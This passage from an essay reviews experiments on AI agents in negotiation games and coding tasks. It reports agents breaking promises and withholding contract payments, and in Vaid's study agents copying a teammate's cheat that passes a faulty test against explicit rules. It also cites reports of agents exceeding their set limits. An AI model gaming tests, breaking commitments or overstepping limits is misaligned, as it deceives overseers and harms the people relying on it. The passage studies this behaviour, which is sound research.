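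The agents were also poor at exploiting a strong position. On boards where only one player needed help, the code contract for squares raised that player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the score of the stronger player, who could have charged for helping. In 49% of cases on these boards, the players agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares.

Breaking promises did not make Qwen-3-30B successful either. On boards where both players needed help, two copies of it averaged 6 points each without a contract, while two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 70. Qwen-3-30B did better when it moved first against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It kept only 6 of its 102 promises and scored 51.5 points, against 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Enforcement through the code contract for squares raised both scores, to 65.2 for Qwen-3-30B and 48.5 for GPT-4.1.

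### When another agent has already broken the rule

Both of these studies instructed agents to pursue their own gain. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead gave agents programming problems and an explicit rule. Each problem came with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer in just that case. Vaid's instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

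When these agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those who had seen only honest work. Agents working alone had no example to copy, but 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence.

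Punishing or rejecting the first cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

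Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the record showed that it had, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute. Agents may take acceptance as permission, much as the parents at the day-care centres may have learned from the small fine that the manager was lenient. This fits the large effect of the "accepted" label and the fact that agents often gave acceptance as their reason for copying. They may also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass, which fits the fact that many agents copied rejected cheats.

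Under either explanation, these agents differ from the driver for whom keeping up with the traffic is a best response. A teammate's cheating changes only what the next agent knows about how to cheat and about whether anyone will object, without making the same cheat more rewarding.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, however, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had first seen an empty record.

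One model, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But in 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported an incident outside such experiments in which OpenAI's agents went past the limits set for them, and Anthropic reported similar incidents with its own Claude models.

### Strategy, role or training

These results have at least three possible explanations. The agents may be strategic by nature, as the Center for Humane Technology's description of AI suggests. They may be following the role the researchers gave them. Or their training may have given rules so little weight that a modest temptation or a bad example overrides them.

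GPT-5.6-Sol withheld payments, as we would expect from a straightforward maximiser. But an agent that looked only at the game's payoffs would have ignored the instruction not to break the contract, because it carried no penalty and left those payoffs unchanged. Such an agent would also have behaved the same way whether it was selling pizza or computing services. In nearly three quarters of its games as a customer, Claude Opus 5 never broke the contract first, although withholding the last payment would usually have been safe and profitable. Unless Claude overlooked this opportunity, the contract had some influence on it even when it was told to maximise utility.

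One could keep the strategic reading by counting obedience to instructions as part of the agent's payoff, but then no experiment could provide evidence against that reading.

The role reading explains the ContractSim results better. Most breaches occurred when the user had stressed only profit, and few occurred when the user had also asked the agents not to break the contract. If this reading is right, the agents kept the contract because their user wanted them to, which doesn't show that they treated their obligations to the other party as binding. A user who wanted the contract broken could presumably get the agents to break it.

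However, the role can't explain why models with the same instruction to be selfish broke between 1% and 94% of their promises in CT-Bench. It also doesn't easily explain why Vaid's agents cheated, since their instructions explicitly ruled out the cheat. A defender could reply that the sentence about acceptance gave them a second goal, to pass the tests, which conflicted with the rule. This would explain why so many cheated after reading that sentence, but not why a third of agents cheated after seeing a reviewer reject the same cheat.

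The best evidence that training affects how much weight models give to rules is that different models behave differently under identical instructions. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna nearly always copied an accepted cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the faulty test and reported it, so inability doesn't explain the difference. But models from different companies differ in many ways, and none of these studies trained two versions of the same model with different emphasis on following rules. Training alone doesn't fix the weight of a rule either, since the cheating rate among copies of gpt-5.6-luna went from 7% to 94% without any change to the model.

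The role reading therefore fits ContractSim best, and a weakly held rule fits Vaid's results best. Another version of ContractSim could help separate these explanations by asking agents only to carry out the contract, without mentioning utility or violations. If the breaches largely disappeared, the instruction to maximise probably caused them. If agents still withheld the last payment, they would be doing so without having been asked to put profit first.
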